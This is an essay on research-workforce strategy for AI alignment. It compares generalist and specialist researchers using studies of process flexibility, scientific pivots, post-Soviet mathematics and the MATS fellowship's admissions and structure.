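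In a case study based on real plants and 16 vehicles, with figures altered to protect company data, six extra links gave 94% of the benefit of total flexibility, which would have needed 110. In *Design for Process Flexibility*, Chou, Chua and colleagues (2010) repeated the ten-plant simulation with slightly less variable demand and got sales of 864 for single-product plants, 949 for the closed chain and 955 for total flexibility. They also proved that, with normally distributed demand, the chain keeps at least 96% of the sales of total flexibility however many plants there are. But single-product plants in a very large system would already keep about 87%, so a chain that keeps 96% captures only about 70% of the possible gain.

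The chain is also not always the best design of its size. *Optimality of Random Regular Graphs in Sparse Network Designs* (2026) notes that most work in this area has shown that a few links are enough, not where best to place them, and that even networks that average two links each can beat the long chain. The difference probably matters little to a funder, since Jordan and Graves found many arrangements that were nearly as good as each other.

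Similar results hold for people. Jordan, Inman and Blumenfeld (2004), in *Chained cross-training of workers for robust performance*, modelled maintenance workers in a manufacturing plant. A chain of workers with two skills each gave most of the benefit of training every worker in every skill, and still worked well when the mix of tasks changed substantially. Boise State University's summary of the study describes a team of 13 covering four trades, including electricians and welders. It adds that a chain may not be the best choice where the workload varies little, and that more training may be worthwhile where training is cheap.

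### Researchers who know two neighbouring agendas

The equivalent in alignment would be a field where some people know interpretability and evaluations, others know evaluations and control, and nobody has to know all three. If control suddenly needed more people and interpretability fewer, people who knew evaluations and control would move to control, and people who knew interpretability and evaluations would take over their evaluation work. This would shift effort from interpretability to control without anyone switching directly between the two.

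The links can also connect similar products or agendas. Jordan and Graves give the example of one plant that builds trucks and vans and another that builds vans and cars, which connects trucks to cars without a plant that builds both. In alignment, learning a second agenda close to the first should reduce output by less than 15%, because more knowledge carries over. This favors T-shaped researchers whose second agenda is close to their first, provided that they do not all choose the same pair, since a hundred people who know both interpretability and evaluations would link only those two agendas.

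The 1995 published version of *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* includes a test that a funder could adapt. The test identifies the group of products most likely to have unmet demand while plants that cannot make them have spare capacity. In alignment, a funder could ask which group of agendas is most likely to run short of people while researchers who cannot help are left with less useful work elsewhere. Agent foundations is an obvious candidate because it shares little with the experimental agendas. Linking it to them would take people with an unusual combination of skills. Such links may be the most expensive to create but also among the most useful. In the factory simulation, the single link that closed the chain raised sales from 929 to 950.

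The analogy fails most seriously when nearly all the need falls on one agenda. In the simulation, demand for each product varied independently and never exceeded 180 units, so high demand for one product usually came with low demand for another. Chou and colleagues examined the opposite extreme, where all demand falls on one product chosen at random. A fully flexible system can still meet all of it, but a chain can use only the two plants that make that product.

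If 100 researchers were spread evenly over ten agendas and only one agenda turned out to matter, 10 specialists could work on it. A chain, in which each person can work on two agendas, would supply 20 people, and full generalists would supply all 100. The chain therefore gets 11% of the possible gain, compared with 96% in the factory. The two-agenda model above is similarly extreme, because it treats all work on the wrong agenda as worthless. The real field probably lies between this extreme and the factory. Interpretability researchers' return to neurons was a modest change that left most other work as useful as before, but the arrival of language models affected several agendas at once.

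The original simulations also assume that breadth requires only the investment needed to create each link, so a plant that makes two products is as productive as one that makes a single product. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) criticises this assumption, which is common in the field, and cites evidence that plants lose productivity as they take on more products, partly because they spend time changing over between them. Its model lets a plant's capacity depend on how many products it makes, and lets demand depend on where the products come from. In the paper's worked example, allowing for these effects could make the best design either more or less flexible, and it improved the objective (expected profit minus investment) by up to 3.2%. The gain is small and comes from a single example, but it shows that the calculation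 should include the productivity lost to breadth from the start.

The factory model also leaves out retraining time, which matters more as chains get longer. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a researcher who moves to their second agenda loses three months settling in. To shift one person's worth of effort across five links, five people must each move one step, and together they lose 15 months. A single specialist who retrained directly for the distant agenda would lose slightly less, 14.4 months, if *r* were 1.2 years. A chain of researchers is therefore best at moving effort over one or two links, and for a longer move, retraining a few specialists may lose less time.

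## How much do researchers lose when they change subject?

Researchers who study science have measured, mostly using citations, how much scientists in general lose when they change subject. They find a large loss for moves to distant subjects, but the loss may be much smaller for a move from, say, interpretability to evaluations.

### The pivot penalty

The largest study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), compared 25.8 million scientific papers with their authors' earlier work. It measured the size of each pivot by calculating the share of references that went to each journal, both in the new paper and in the researcher's earlier work. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of these two sets of shares, so it is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they have no journal in common.

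Suppose 80% of a researcher's citations used to go to one journal and 20% to another, and in a new paper the shares are reversed. The size of the pivot is then

1 − (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1 − 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.53.

A paper that cites none of the journals the researcher cited before has a pivot of 1, while changing the split of citations between two journals from 80/20 to 60/40 gives a pivot of about 0.06.

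Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. If pivot size made no difference, both figures would be about 5%. The penalty for larger pivots also appears in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Part of this gap arises because researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to pivot, and their next papers might have done poorly anyway. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty was smaller but did not disappear. That comparison controls for lasting differences in ability, but not for people pivoting at a bad time, such as after running out of ideas.

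To deal with this, Hill and colleagues studied retractions, which can push researchers out of an area against their plans. In a retraction, a journal withdraws a published paper, often because of error or fraud. They followed 164,988 researchers who had drawn on a paper that was later retracted and compared them with similar researchers who had not. After the retraction, the affected researchers moved further from their earlier work, and their new papers had less impact. This is better evidence that pivoting itself reduces impact, but it isn't conclusive. A retraction can also damage the reputation of everyone working in the area, which would reduce their citations even if they stayed in it.

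In 2020, scientists from many fields began studying COVID-19, and papers about it attracted unusual attention. But even among these papers, those by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work tended to have less impact. An urgent topic can raise the value of everyone's work on it without removing the disadvantage of a large change of subject.

Larger teams, new co-authors and funding for the work did not remove the penalty. Early-career researchers also had a penalty, although they have less invested in an old subject. This is discouraging for a funder, since money and collaborators are the easiest things to offer. However, Hill and colleagues compared papers written under ordinary conditions. They did not test a retraining programme, such as a grant to spend six months learning a new area before having to produce results in it.

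The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version of the study, praised the study's data and breadth. The reviewer thought it said too little about the benefits of pivoting, and questioned its use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain the penalty. If papers in an unfamiliar area take longer to be cited, an early citation count will make them look worse than they are.

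### Changing subject before the first job

The early-career researchers in these data had already published. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) looked at an earlier stage, using all 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large public university between 2013 and 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5% wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

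After allowing for grades and other differences, the average pivot reduced an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. Among those who enrolled, the average pivoter's rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower, which could mean that pivoters took longer or that more of them never finished. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much pivoters published or how often others cited them. Pivoters were also no more likely to be among the most cited fifth of their cohort, so there was no sign that pivoting is a risky strategy that occasionally brings great success.

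Newcomers therefore seem to lose time more than quality, though the comparison covers only the applicants the university chose. If committees admitted pivoters only when they looked unusually promising, the good results of those admitted would hide part of the disadvantage.

A recommendation from someone who had published in the new subject seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty. This result was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the other two. If the effect is real, some of the penalty comes from evaluators' doubts about an unfamiliar candidate, which a mentor in the new field could settle with fairly little effort.

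### What it takes to make a scientist move

Funders also need to know whether researchers will move at all. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. He used competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets aside roughly $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each topic resembled scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. If scientists pass over a well-funded competition on a distant topic and enter a smaller one close to their own work, the difference in funding indicates how much they dislike moving.

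Similarity to earlier work mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In the formal model, scientists valued a project one standard deviation closer to their earlier work as much as a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding. That increase was an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of a 2018 version reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

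One standard deviation is a small change of subject. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a project one standard deviation closer to the scientist's past work would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. It would take the fourfold increase for the scientist to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial. Both projects are vaccine trials in the same animal, and the difference between them looks smaller than the difference between interpretability and evaluations.

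In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work would cost roughly $4 million, about half of what MIRI spent in its most expensive year. The NIH's competitions offered less than that. Myers compared proposals of equal quality whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers and moved closer to the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers concluded that a lasting change of focus might take much larger sums.

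These sums are grants, which pay for work that may be valuable, so they don't measure lost research. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra expense. The sums also reflect the cost of equipment, which matters less in alignment. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while most alignment experiments run on computers that can be used for any agenda. The sums reflect scientists' preferences too, since some may refuse to move simply because they like their subject. Alignment researchers may be easier to persuade if they chose the field for its goal, but some are probably just as attached to their own agenda.

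Myers knew of no grant whose only purpose was to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always expect papers in return. If Hill and colleagues are right that the first papers after a pivot tend to do worse, a funder that judges people on those papers will discourage the changes of subject it wants.

### How physicists moved when their field changed

Even without a funder directing them, scientists move when their field changes. In high-energy physics, for example, progress had come mainly from ever larger particle colliders. The Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2010, produced only results that existing theory had predicted, while astronomers found new ways to study dark matter and black holes. Gautheron (2025), in *Balancing specialization and adaptation in a transforming scientific landscape*, followed 2,108 physicists between 2000 and 2019 to see how they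 responded.

The more detailed results below come from an early version of the same study, which covered 2,195 physicists. Gautheron sorted the vocabulary of their abstracts into 16 research areas and compared each person's mixture of areas in 2000–2009 with their mixture in 2015–2019. A change score of 0 means someone divided their attention the same way in both periods, and a score of 1 means they moved all of it. Half the physicists scored between 0.21 and 0.40. In a decade that changed their field considerably, a typical physicist moved about a third of their attention or less.

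Gautheron then used a branch of mathematics called optimal transport to infer the costs of these movements. The usual problem is to find the cheapest way to carry ore from mines to factories when the distances are known. Gautheron already knew the movements, so the task was to find the costs that would give them the lowest total cost of any possible arrangement.

The inferred difficulty of moving between two areas had a correlation of 0.72 with the "knowledge gap" between them. This gap is the share of physicists with expertise in the first area who had none in the second. Physicists therefore moved mostly where many people already knew both areas. For example, one physicist who started with neutrinos from exploding stars later used neutrinos to search for dark matter. A chain of alignment researchers who each know two neighbouring agendas would make this sort of move easier.

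Physicists changed subject more if they already had expertise in many areas or if their collaborators had varied expertise, and collaborators mattered most for moves between distant areas. Physicists with large networks of collaborators changed less. A specialist might therefore get some of the benefits of breadth by working with people from other agendas, which would take less time than learning those agendas. But together, these factors and a physicist's original area explained only 15% of the variation in how much people changed.

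The study includes only physicists who published at least five papers in each period, so it misses anyone who tried to change subject and left the field. It also measures how much physicists moved, not how good their work was afterwards. Physicists with broad expertise may have moved more because their breadth made it easier, or because they were restless, which would also explain how they became broad.

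### Is a settled niche a good thing?

One reason researchers stay in a subject is to avoid having to learn a new one. The alignment researcher Leo Gao has described another reason: papers are much faster to write once a researcher has settled into a niche. The researcher already has working code and knows the literature and the easiest route to a publishable result. Supervisors can pass this routine on to their students, who then finish their PhDs sooner.

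Gao argued that this efficiency reduces scientific value, especially the chance of a big breakthrough. Breakthroughs require risky bets, often on work that looks unlike anything before it. Researchers who make such bets spend more time building basic tools and following dead ends, and they often have to change direction without knowing when they will have a result. Gao was not certain of the argument but thought that people who depend less on academic rewards should consider it.

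The efficiency claim is well supported. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) reports that when a researcher's specialisation rose by one standard deviation, each of their papers received about 25.7% more citations. Conversely, someone one standard deviation less specialised would receive about a fifth fewer. That is close to the 15% loss from breadth in the illustrative model. However, citations per paper measure only part of a researcher's output, and nobody knows how many standard deviations separate a generalist in alignment from a specialist. In the study, the benefit of specialisation shrank over a career but never became a disadvantage.

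Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, looked instead at how often scientists switch. The most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers, but more than average later. The early difference doesn't necessarily mean that switching did any harm, since people may have switched because their first topic was too hard to make progress on. The later difference could mean that established scientists have the staff and reputation to switch safely.

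The evidence about breakthroughs is weaker. Hill and colleagues found that big pivots produce less than their share of the top 5% most cited papers, the opposite of what we would expect if changing subject were a gamble with occasional large wins. But the top 5% is a low bar for a breakthrough. Many of those pivots also took people into subjects where others were already experts, while Gao was describing work in which nobody is an expert yet, so a newcomer is at less of a disadvantage.

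Someone replying to Gao agreed that academia rewards long-term specialisation too much, but said that effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of alignment research, rewards it too little. They argued that each extra generalist soon adds little to a community, while easy access to specialists with rare skills remains valuable. Both criticisms may be right, because a university department full of people with settled niches could use more exploration, while a small field full of people who have read a little of everything could use more depth. The argument about extra generalists also fits the model in which a new agenda has few places.

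Another commenter, an independent researcher, had decided not to specialise because enough people in alignment and governance were already doing so. The commenter said they produced less as a result, and hoped grantmakers would take this into account. If grantmakers don't, researchers who stay generalists for the good of the field will find it harder to get funded than specialists.

### How far this applies to alignment

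Many moves between alignment agendas are probably short by the standards of science as a whole. Interpretability, evaluations and control share an experimental base and places to publish, mainly preprints and a few machine-learning conferences. A measure of distance based on cited journals would therefore show a small pivot between them, even for someone who had to learn an entirely new set of questions. A move from agent foundations to evaluations would probably count as a large pivot. The penalty for the largest pivots may be a reasonable estimate of the loss from that move, but it probably exaggerates the loss from the shorter ones.

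Gautheron's approach might suit alignment better, because it relies on the words in abstracts. Gautheron reproduced some of the results using papers in computational linguistics, which is much closer to alignment than particle physics is. A funder could use the approach to estimate, for each pair of agendas, how many people already have expertise in both, and so where researchers are likely to lose a lot by switching.

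Citations also don't measure how much a paper improves safety. Researchers cite work that they find useful or interesting, or that comes from people they know, so a newcomer may receive fewer citations partly because nobody in the new field has heard of them. That hurts the newcomer, but an AI company can use the work just as well if it is sound. Citations can also overstate a paper's value, since a paper in a crowded agenda can attract hundreds of them without making any AI system safer. The loss in safety from changing subject may therefore be larger or smaller than the loss in citations, though some of the citation loss must reflect inexperience, since people do worse work when they don't know a subject.

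A researcher whose agenda is failing has to choose between continuing to do good work on an unpromising subject and doing worse work on a promising one. Comparing those two options matters most for a change of direction, but these studies don't do that either. Hill and colleagues compared researchers who moved a long way with researchers who stayed close to their earlier work, most of whom presumably had a subject worth staying in. Even in the retraction study, the researchers in the comparison group had not lost a paper they relied on.

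Suppose that only top papers matter and that the headline drop, from 7.4% to 2.2% of a researcher's papers, is permanent. The researcher then produces top papers about 30% as often as before. Moving is still worthwhile if a top paper in the old agenda has become worth less than about 30% of one in the new agenda. If the penalty fades, or if the new agenda is close to the old one, a much smaller difference in value is enough. A large pivot penalty is therefore a poor reason to stay in an agenda that has stopped being useful, though it is a good reason not to move on a whim.

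A comparison of papers by pivot size does not show how long the penalty lasts, which we need to know to convert it into retraining time. On the same assumptions, a researcher who made the largest kind of pivot would lose about 70% of their useful output while the penalty lasted. The penalty would have to stay at full strength for about 20 months for them to lose 1.2 years of output, the first break-even in the illustrative model. Such a long penalty is plausible for a mathematician who turns to experiments on language models, but less so for an interpretability researcher who takes up control, especially as comparisons within the same person give a smaller penalty.

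The evidence so far does not favour generalists. The pivot penalty measures what people lose by moving away from their earlier work, whether that work was narrow or broad. In Gautheron's study, physicists with broad expertise moved more, but there is no evidence that they lost less. Testing whether breadth protects people requires comparing generalists and specialists who face the same change, as the studies of mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union do.

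## Do generalists or specialists do better when knowledge moves fast?

A popular argument for breadth is that specialists' knowledge goes out of date when a subject changes quickly. The journalist David Epstein told Big Think about a study of patents in which the contributions of inventors who worked across many classes of technology had grown since about the 1990s. Experience can also make people inflexible. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five water-jug puzzles that could all be solved the same way, then more puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, recount that nobody who had worked through the full set noticed the simpler solution. When Luchins warned people to be careful after the same five puzzles, more than 60% found it, so a warning was enough to break the habit for most people, at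 least in a puzzle.

Teodoridis and colleagues expected fast change to favour specialists instead. They assume that researchers mostly make discoveries by combining existing ideas. In a slow-moving subject, specialists gradually use up the good combinations, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When new results arrive quickly, the subject has plenty of new combinations of its own, and people who know it well are the quickest to see which of them matter. Generalists, meanwhile, have to keep up with several literatures. One of the researchers noted in INSEAD Knowledge that the argument goes against a trend in business writing of favouring broad networks.

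### Soviet mathematics after 1989

This is hard to test because good work by specialists may itself make a subject move fast. Teodoridis and colleagues needed a subject that had sped up for reasons unrelated to the people they were studying, and found one in theoretical mathematics. The Soviet government tightly controlled its mathematicians' foreign travel and stopped them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. Soviet mathematicians were strong in every subfield, but they were much further ahead in some, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than in others, such as commutative rings.

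Soviet scientists' results suddenly became available from 1989. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet colleague then mentioned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Teodoridis and colleagues used a database in which staff of the American Mathematical Society assign every paper to a subfield, 33 of them in theoretical mathematics. They followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians, each with at least four papers from 1980 to 1989, up to the year 2000. Specialists were those who had published in only one subfield before the collapse. Generalists were those in the top tenth on an index of how widely they had spread their papers:

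spread = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of papers in each subfield).

Someone who splits their papers evenly between two subfields scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.29, which was just enough to count as a generalist. The broadest person in the sample scored about the same as someone who splits their papers evenly among four or five subfields. These generalists are therefore more like alignment researchers who know two neighbouring agendas than people who have read a little of everything.

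Teodoridis and colleagues classed people as working in a fast area if their earlier papers put them in the top tenth for exposure to the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had contributed most, and everyone else as working in a slow area. Their main measure of output gives each paper one point plus one for every citation it had received by 2014. They compared each person with their own earlier record, which removes lasting differences in talent, and then compared the changes across the groups.

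| Change after the collapse | Papers | Citation-weighted output | Collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slow areas | −8% | −22% | −10% |
| Specialists relative to generalists, fast areas | +27% | +42% | +37% |
| Generalists in fast areas relative to generalists in slow areas | −23% | −37% | −23% |
| Specialists in fast areas relative to specialists in slow areas | +5% | +16% | +18% |

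Teodoridis and colleagues report a gain of about 83% for specialists in citation-weighted output in fast areas. This is larger than the 42% in the table because they measure it against the gap in slow areas, where specialists fell to 0.78 of their earlier position relative to generalists. Multiplying 0.78 by 1.83 gives about 1.42, or a 42% gain.

The gap between specialists and generalists in fast areas comes more from generalists' losses than from specialists' gains. Specialists in fast areas did only modestly better than those in slow ones, and the 5% rise in the number of papers they published could be due to chance. Generalists in fast areas did much worse than those in slow ones, even though they had more new results to work with. Teodoridis and colleagues think that specialists were winning the competition for attention and collaborators. In fast areas, specialists worked more with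 other specialists and less with generalists, while generalists worked less with each other. In slow areas, specialists increasingly chose generalists as partners.

If a specialist publishes a theorem a month before a generalist would have, the generalist loses the credit, but it makes almost no difference to mathematical progress. The generalists' 37% therefore partly reflects credit moving to specialists, so someone funding a whole field can't assume that more specialists would have increased total output by that much.

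The basic result held up in further checks. The gap did not begin to open before 1989, and specialists in fast areas also gained when only papers in the top 5% by citations were counted. The pattern also appeared among authors in Japan, a leading country in mathematics with no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. This makes it less likely that competition for jobs with Soviet emigrants, rather than new results, caused the pattern.

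Teodoridis and colleagues also recalculated each person's spread over time and found no significant changes, so generalists in fast areas do not seem to have narrowed their work in response. Breadth is much easier to justify in the illustrative two-agenda model if generalists specialise once they know which agenda is right. The finding gives some reason to doubt that people do this without encouragement, though nobody had told these mathematicians that one subfield was the right one.

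The study also gives a rough idea of how the breadth cost varies. Teodoridis and colleagues matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records before the collapse. In fast areas, specialists' output rose about 71% relative to generalists'. If both groups there started level, the generalists ended up producing about 41% less than the specialists, compared with the 15% assumed in the illustrative model. A breadth cost of 41% would raise the model's first break-even from 1.2 years of lost output to about 3.3. In slow areas, generalists moved ahead, so there was no breadth cost.

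Those figures come from citations in pure mathematics and include the transfer of credit, so they are not estimates for alignment. They do suggest that breadth is a bigger disadvantage when an agenda moves faster. A funder who trains generalists because an agenda is moving fast may be choosing breadth when that disadvantage is greatest.

### Mathematicians who left the crowded fields

American mathematicians faced new competitors as well as new results. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, left their country after 1992, and roughly a third settled in the US. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, studied how American mathematicians responded. They sorted papers into 73 fields and called the ten most popular in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style". They then checked whether 34,318 Americans who had started publishing before 1992 kept writing in the same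 category as their first paper.

Many mathematicians who had started in Soviet-style fields moved away. The chance that one of their later papers would be outside those fields rose from 30–35% in the 1980s to about 50% by 2005. After adjusting for individual differences and general trends, Borjas and Doran estimated the increase at about 12 percentage points relative to mathematicians who had started in other fields.

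Immigration probably explains only part of this. Mathematicians in Soviet-style fields also moved away from them, by about 9 points, in the rest of the world, which received fewer émigrés relative to its size. Borjas and Doran estimate that competition from the émigrés caused about 7.5 points of the American increase.

The most productive mathematicians moved least, and for about the top 1% by number of papers, the effect of the Soviet arrivals was close to zero. Borjas and Doran think these people gained enough from having Soviet experts nearby to offset the competition. This fits the finding that specialists gained in fast areas. New results seem to have helped people who knew the subject well enough to use them, while crowding drove out many others. But Borjas and Doran did not compare broad researchers with narrow ones, so we can't tell from their study which group found it easier to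 leave.

The study does estimate delay, which studies of the pivot penalty do not. Before 1992, mathematicians from Soviet-style fields published their first paper outside those fields an average of 2.3 years after their previous paper. Afterwards, the average was 5.1 years. For mathematicians moving in the opposite direction, it rose less, from 2.2 to 3.4 years.

Some people publish slowly wherever they work, so we should compare each person with their own usual pace. Their first paper outside the Soviet-style fields took about 0.8 years longer than usual before 1992 and about 2.1 years longer afterwards. If we treat the extra time as lost output, the loss was below the illustrative model's first break-even of 1.2 years before the shock and well above it afterwards.

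Moving may not have caused the extra wait, however. Borjas and Doran point out that people may have moved because they were already struggling to publish. Alignment researchers also publish faster than mathematicians, so the same amount of retraining would probably delay them by less. The increase may still be a useful warning, because Borjas and Doran suggest that it partly reflects congestion, with many people trying to leave one narrow area for another at the same time. If so, retraining takes longest when a whole field has to move, and a funder who looks only at a few researchers who moved in quiet years will underestimate how long it takes.

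### A games sensor in the laboratory

Florenta Teodoridis, who co-wrote the study of specialists and generalists in mathematics, has also found a case where generalists did better. Microsoft sold Kinect, a motion sensor, as an accessory for its Xbox games console. After hackers got it to work with other software, researchers unexpectedly had a cheap way to track movement. Roboticists used it to help robots navigate, and archaeologists used it to build explorable 3D models of historical sites.

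Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, studied researchers who had never worked on motion sensing. They matched people of similar ability who differed in how varied their earlier publications were, then checked who used the Kinect motion sensor. Teodoridis (2021), in *Don’t underestimate the role of generalists in innovation*, reports that researchers with more diverse records were three times as likely as more specialised ones to use the sensor in later work. Nagle and Teodoridis also found that the diverse group was more successful at turning this unfamiliar technology into influential research.

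Teodoridis's explanation is that a new technology can replace deep expertise. Before Kinect, researchers who wanted to track movement had to know a lot about motion sensing or work with someone who did. Afterwards they only needed to see a possible use for the sensor, and people who knew about several subjects had more chances to see one. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* draws on the same hack and describes a similar effect on teams, which needed motion-sensing specialists less and could more easily include specialists from other areas.

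However, the threefold difference concerns only who used Kinect, whereas the mathematics study counted everything people published in theoretical mathematics. Researchers who take up a new tool don't necessarily do more good research, and a specialist with no use for a motion sensor loses nothing by ignoring it. Specialists who ignored Kinect may have been just as productive overall.

### Does it matter where the news comes from?

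A natural way to reconcile these findings is that specialists gain when new knowledge comes from within their subject, and generalists gain when it comes from outside or makes the subject obsolete. The Soviet results came from within mathematics and addressed problems that specialists were already trying to solve. Kinect came from the games industry, and its users in the study had no background in motion sensing.

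The reconciliation is plausible, but the two cases also differ in how much expertise people needed to use the new knowledge. A Soviet theorem about integral equations was useful only to someone who could follow it, whereas Kinect did much of the difficult work for its users. Perhaps who gains depends more on the expertise required than on where the knowledge came from. The two explanations would give different predictions for a difficult theory from another subject, or for an easy tool that an agenda's own researchers build, but neither study includes such a case.

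The mathematics study offers slight evidence that the origin of new knowledge matters. In slow areas, specialists fell 22% behind generalists after the Soviet collapse. Those areas were presumably slow before 1989 too, so their pace does not easily explain why the gap changed then. Perhaps generalists were better placed to use Soviet results that arrived from other subfields. Teodoridis and colleagues did not test this, and an unrelated trend could have produced the same pattern.

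There is less support for the idea that generalists gain when a subject becomes obsolete. Teodoridis and colleagues say that their results may not apply to scientific revolutions, in which researchers must give up the foundations of their subject, as physicists did when Einstein's mechanics replaced Newton's. They cite the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that specialists tend to resist such changes, and add that specialists' methods may then give them no advantage over generalists. That would only put specialists level with generalists. To move ahead, generalists would need to know something useful in the new subject or learn it faster, and none of these studies measured either.

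### The kinds of change that alignment researchers face

Much of the fast change in alignment happens within individual research agendas. After Cammarata argued that single neurons are mostly understandable, two other groups published measurements within seven weeks. Experienced interpretability researchers could use these results immediately because they already knew the old debate about neurons and the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Someone who divided their time between interpretability and two other agendas might have needed weeks to catch up. The evidence from the mathematicians, which favours specialists, is a reasonable guide to this sort of change.

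The arrival of language models was closer to the Kinect case. AI companies built the models for their own purposes, and alignment researchers found them easy to experiment on. The models also made much earlier alignment work less useful, which did not happen to mathematicians' work after 1989. Breadth probably helped more here, or at least specialists lost more of their lead.

The speed of AI progress is therefore a weak argument for training generalists. A better argument would be that the most important news for alignment often comes from outside its existing agendas, and that researchers can use it without years of preparation. That has clearly happened once. A funder who expects it to happen every few years has a much stronger case for breadth than one who relies mainly on the number of new papers.

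Alignment also differs from mathematics in that its findings can go out of date, which could weaken specialists' advantage. Soviet mathematicians' discoveries did not make older theorems false, so specialists kept everything they knew and added to it, whereas an alignment researcher's findings may describe only the models of a particular year. When Anthropic's misalignment tests stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, some of what evaluators knew about running such tests became outdated too. Specialists keep less of their lead over generalists when their knowledge becomes outdated quickly, although generalists' knowledge of the same agenda becomes outdated as well.

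None of these studies covers alignment, or any field where companies replace the main object of study every few months. They also measure research by papers and citations, not by whether it made anything safer. Someone could repeat part of the mathematics study by calculating how widely each alignment researcher's work was spread across agendas before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then comparing their work before and after. The main difficulty would be finding enough researchers. Teodoridis and colleagues had thousands of people with at least four earlier papers each, and the alignment field of 2022 could probably provide only a fraction of that number.

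## What do fellowships such as MATS teach, and does it help people change agenda?

How easily alignment researchers can change agenda probably depends partly on how they entered the field. Since late 2021, 631 people have passed through MATS, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS gives most newcomers one mentor and one project, which should produce specialists. But fellows also spend about three months living and working alongside people who work on other agendas.

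### A summer at MATS

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made around 120 offers, according to an unsigned analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026). Applicants first chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research or theory. Those who advanced could then apply to specific streams, where mentors ranked the applicants they wanted.

For empirical research, a formula decided who got as far as choosing streams. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives it as

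score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Someone with 80 out of 100 on everything would score 80, 74 or 64 overall. A researcher hoping to use the fellowship to move to a distant agenda would start at a disadvantage, much as PhD applicants who changed subject did in the study by Xiang and colleagues.

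Mentors in interpretability and control, both experimental agendas, also seemed to look for somewhat different skills. In interpretability streams, applicants with a mathematics score one standard deviation higher had roughly three times the odds of making at least one mentor's list, while software engineering scores made little difference. In control streams, a software engineering score one standard deviation higher raised the odds by about 60%, and mathematics raised them by much less. These estimates are rough because interpretability mentors ranked only 41 applicants and control mentors only 59.

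Applicants seem to have been quite flexible. When choosing streams, 604 people applied to at least one on interpretability, 699 to one on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 627 to one on control. These figures add up to nearly the number of people who applied to the whole programme, which means many applicants must have been willing to work in more than one agenda. By the end of the summer, most of those admitted had three months' experience in just one agenda.

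The fellowship ran from June to August. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) says fellows usually spend the first weeks refining or rethinking a project idea with their mentor. How much choice they have depends on the stream. In one that Anthropic organised, dozens of researchers from several organisations pitched projects, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assigned the direction and fellows decided how to pursue it.

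Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning, stuck projects and careers. In past cohorts, fellows handed in a research plan about halfway through and presented their results at a symposium at the end.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which MATS expects them to work much more independently. About 75% of fellows continue, so the extension accounts for roughly 60% of all fellows' time at MATS. If everyone who continued stayed for a full year, that share would be about 75%.

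### One project, many neighbours

Nearly everything compulsory at MATS builds depth. MATS asks fellows to spend 40 hours a week on their research, which normally means one project within one mentor's agenda. The research plan and the final presentation both cover that project, and reviewers use them to decide who gets an extension. A fellow who spent half the summer reading about other agendas would have less to show the reviewers.

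Fellows gain breadth mostly from other people. They share an office, meals and housing, and can give short weekly talks about their research interests. MATS also runs seminars on a range of safety research. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after attending in the winter of 2022–23, recalls that fellows could find out what everyone else was working on without committing to anything. His account is a testimonial on MATS's own website, but it is plausible, and learning about other work this way takes far less time than doing a second project.

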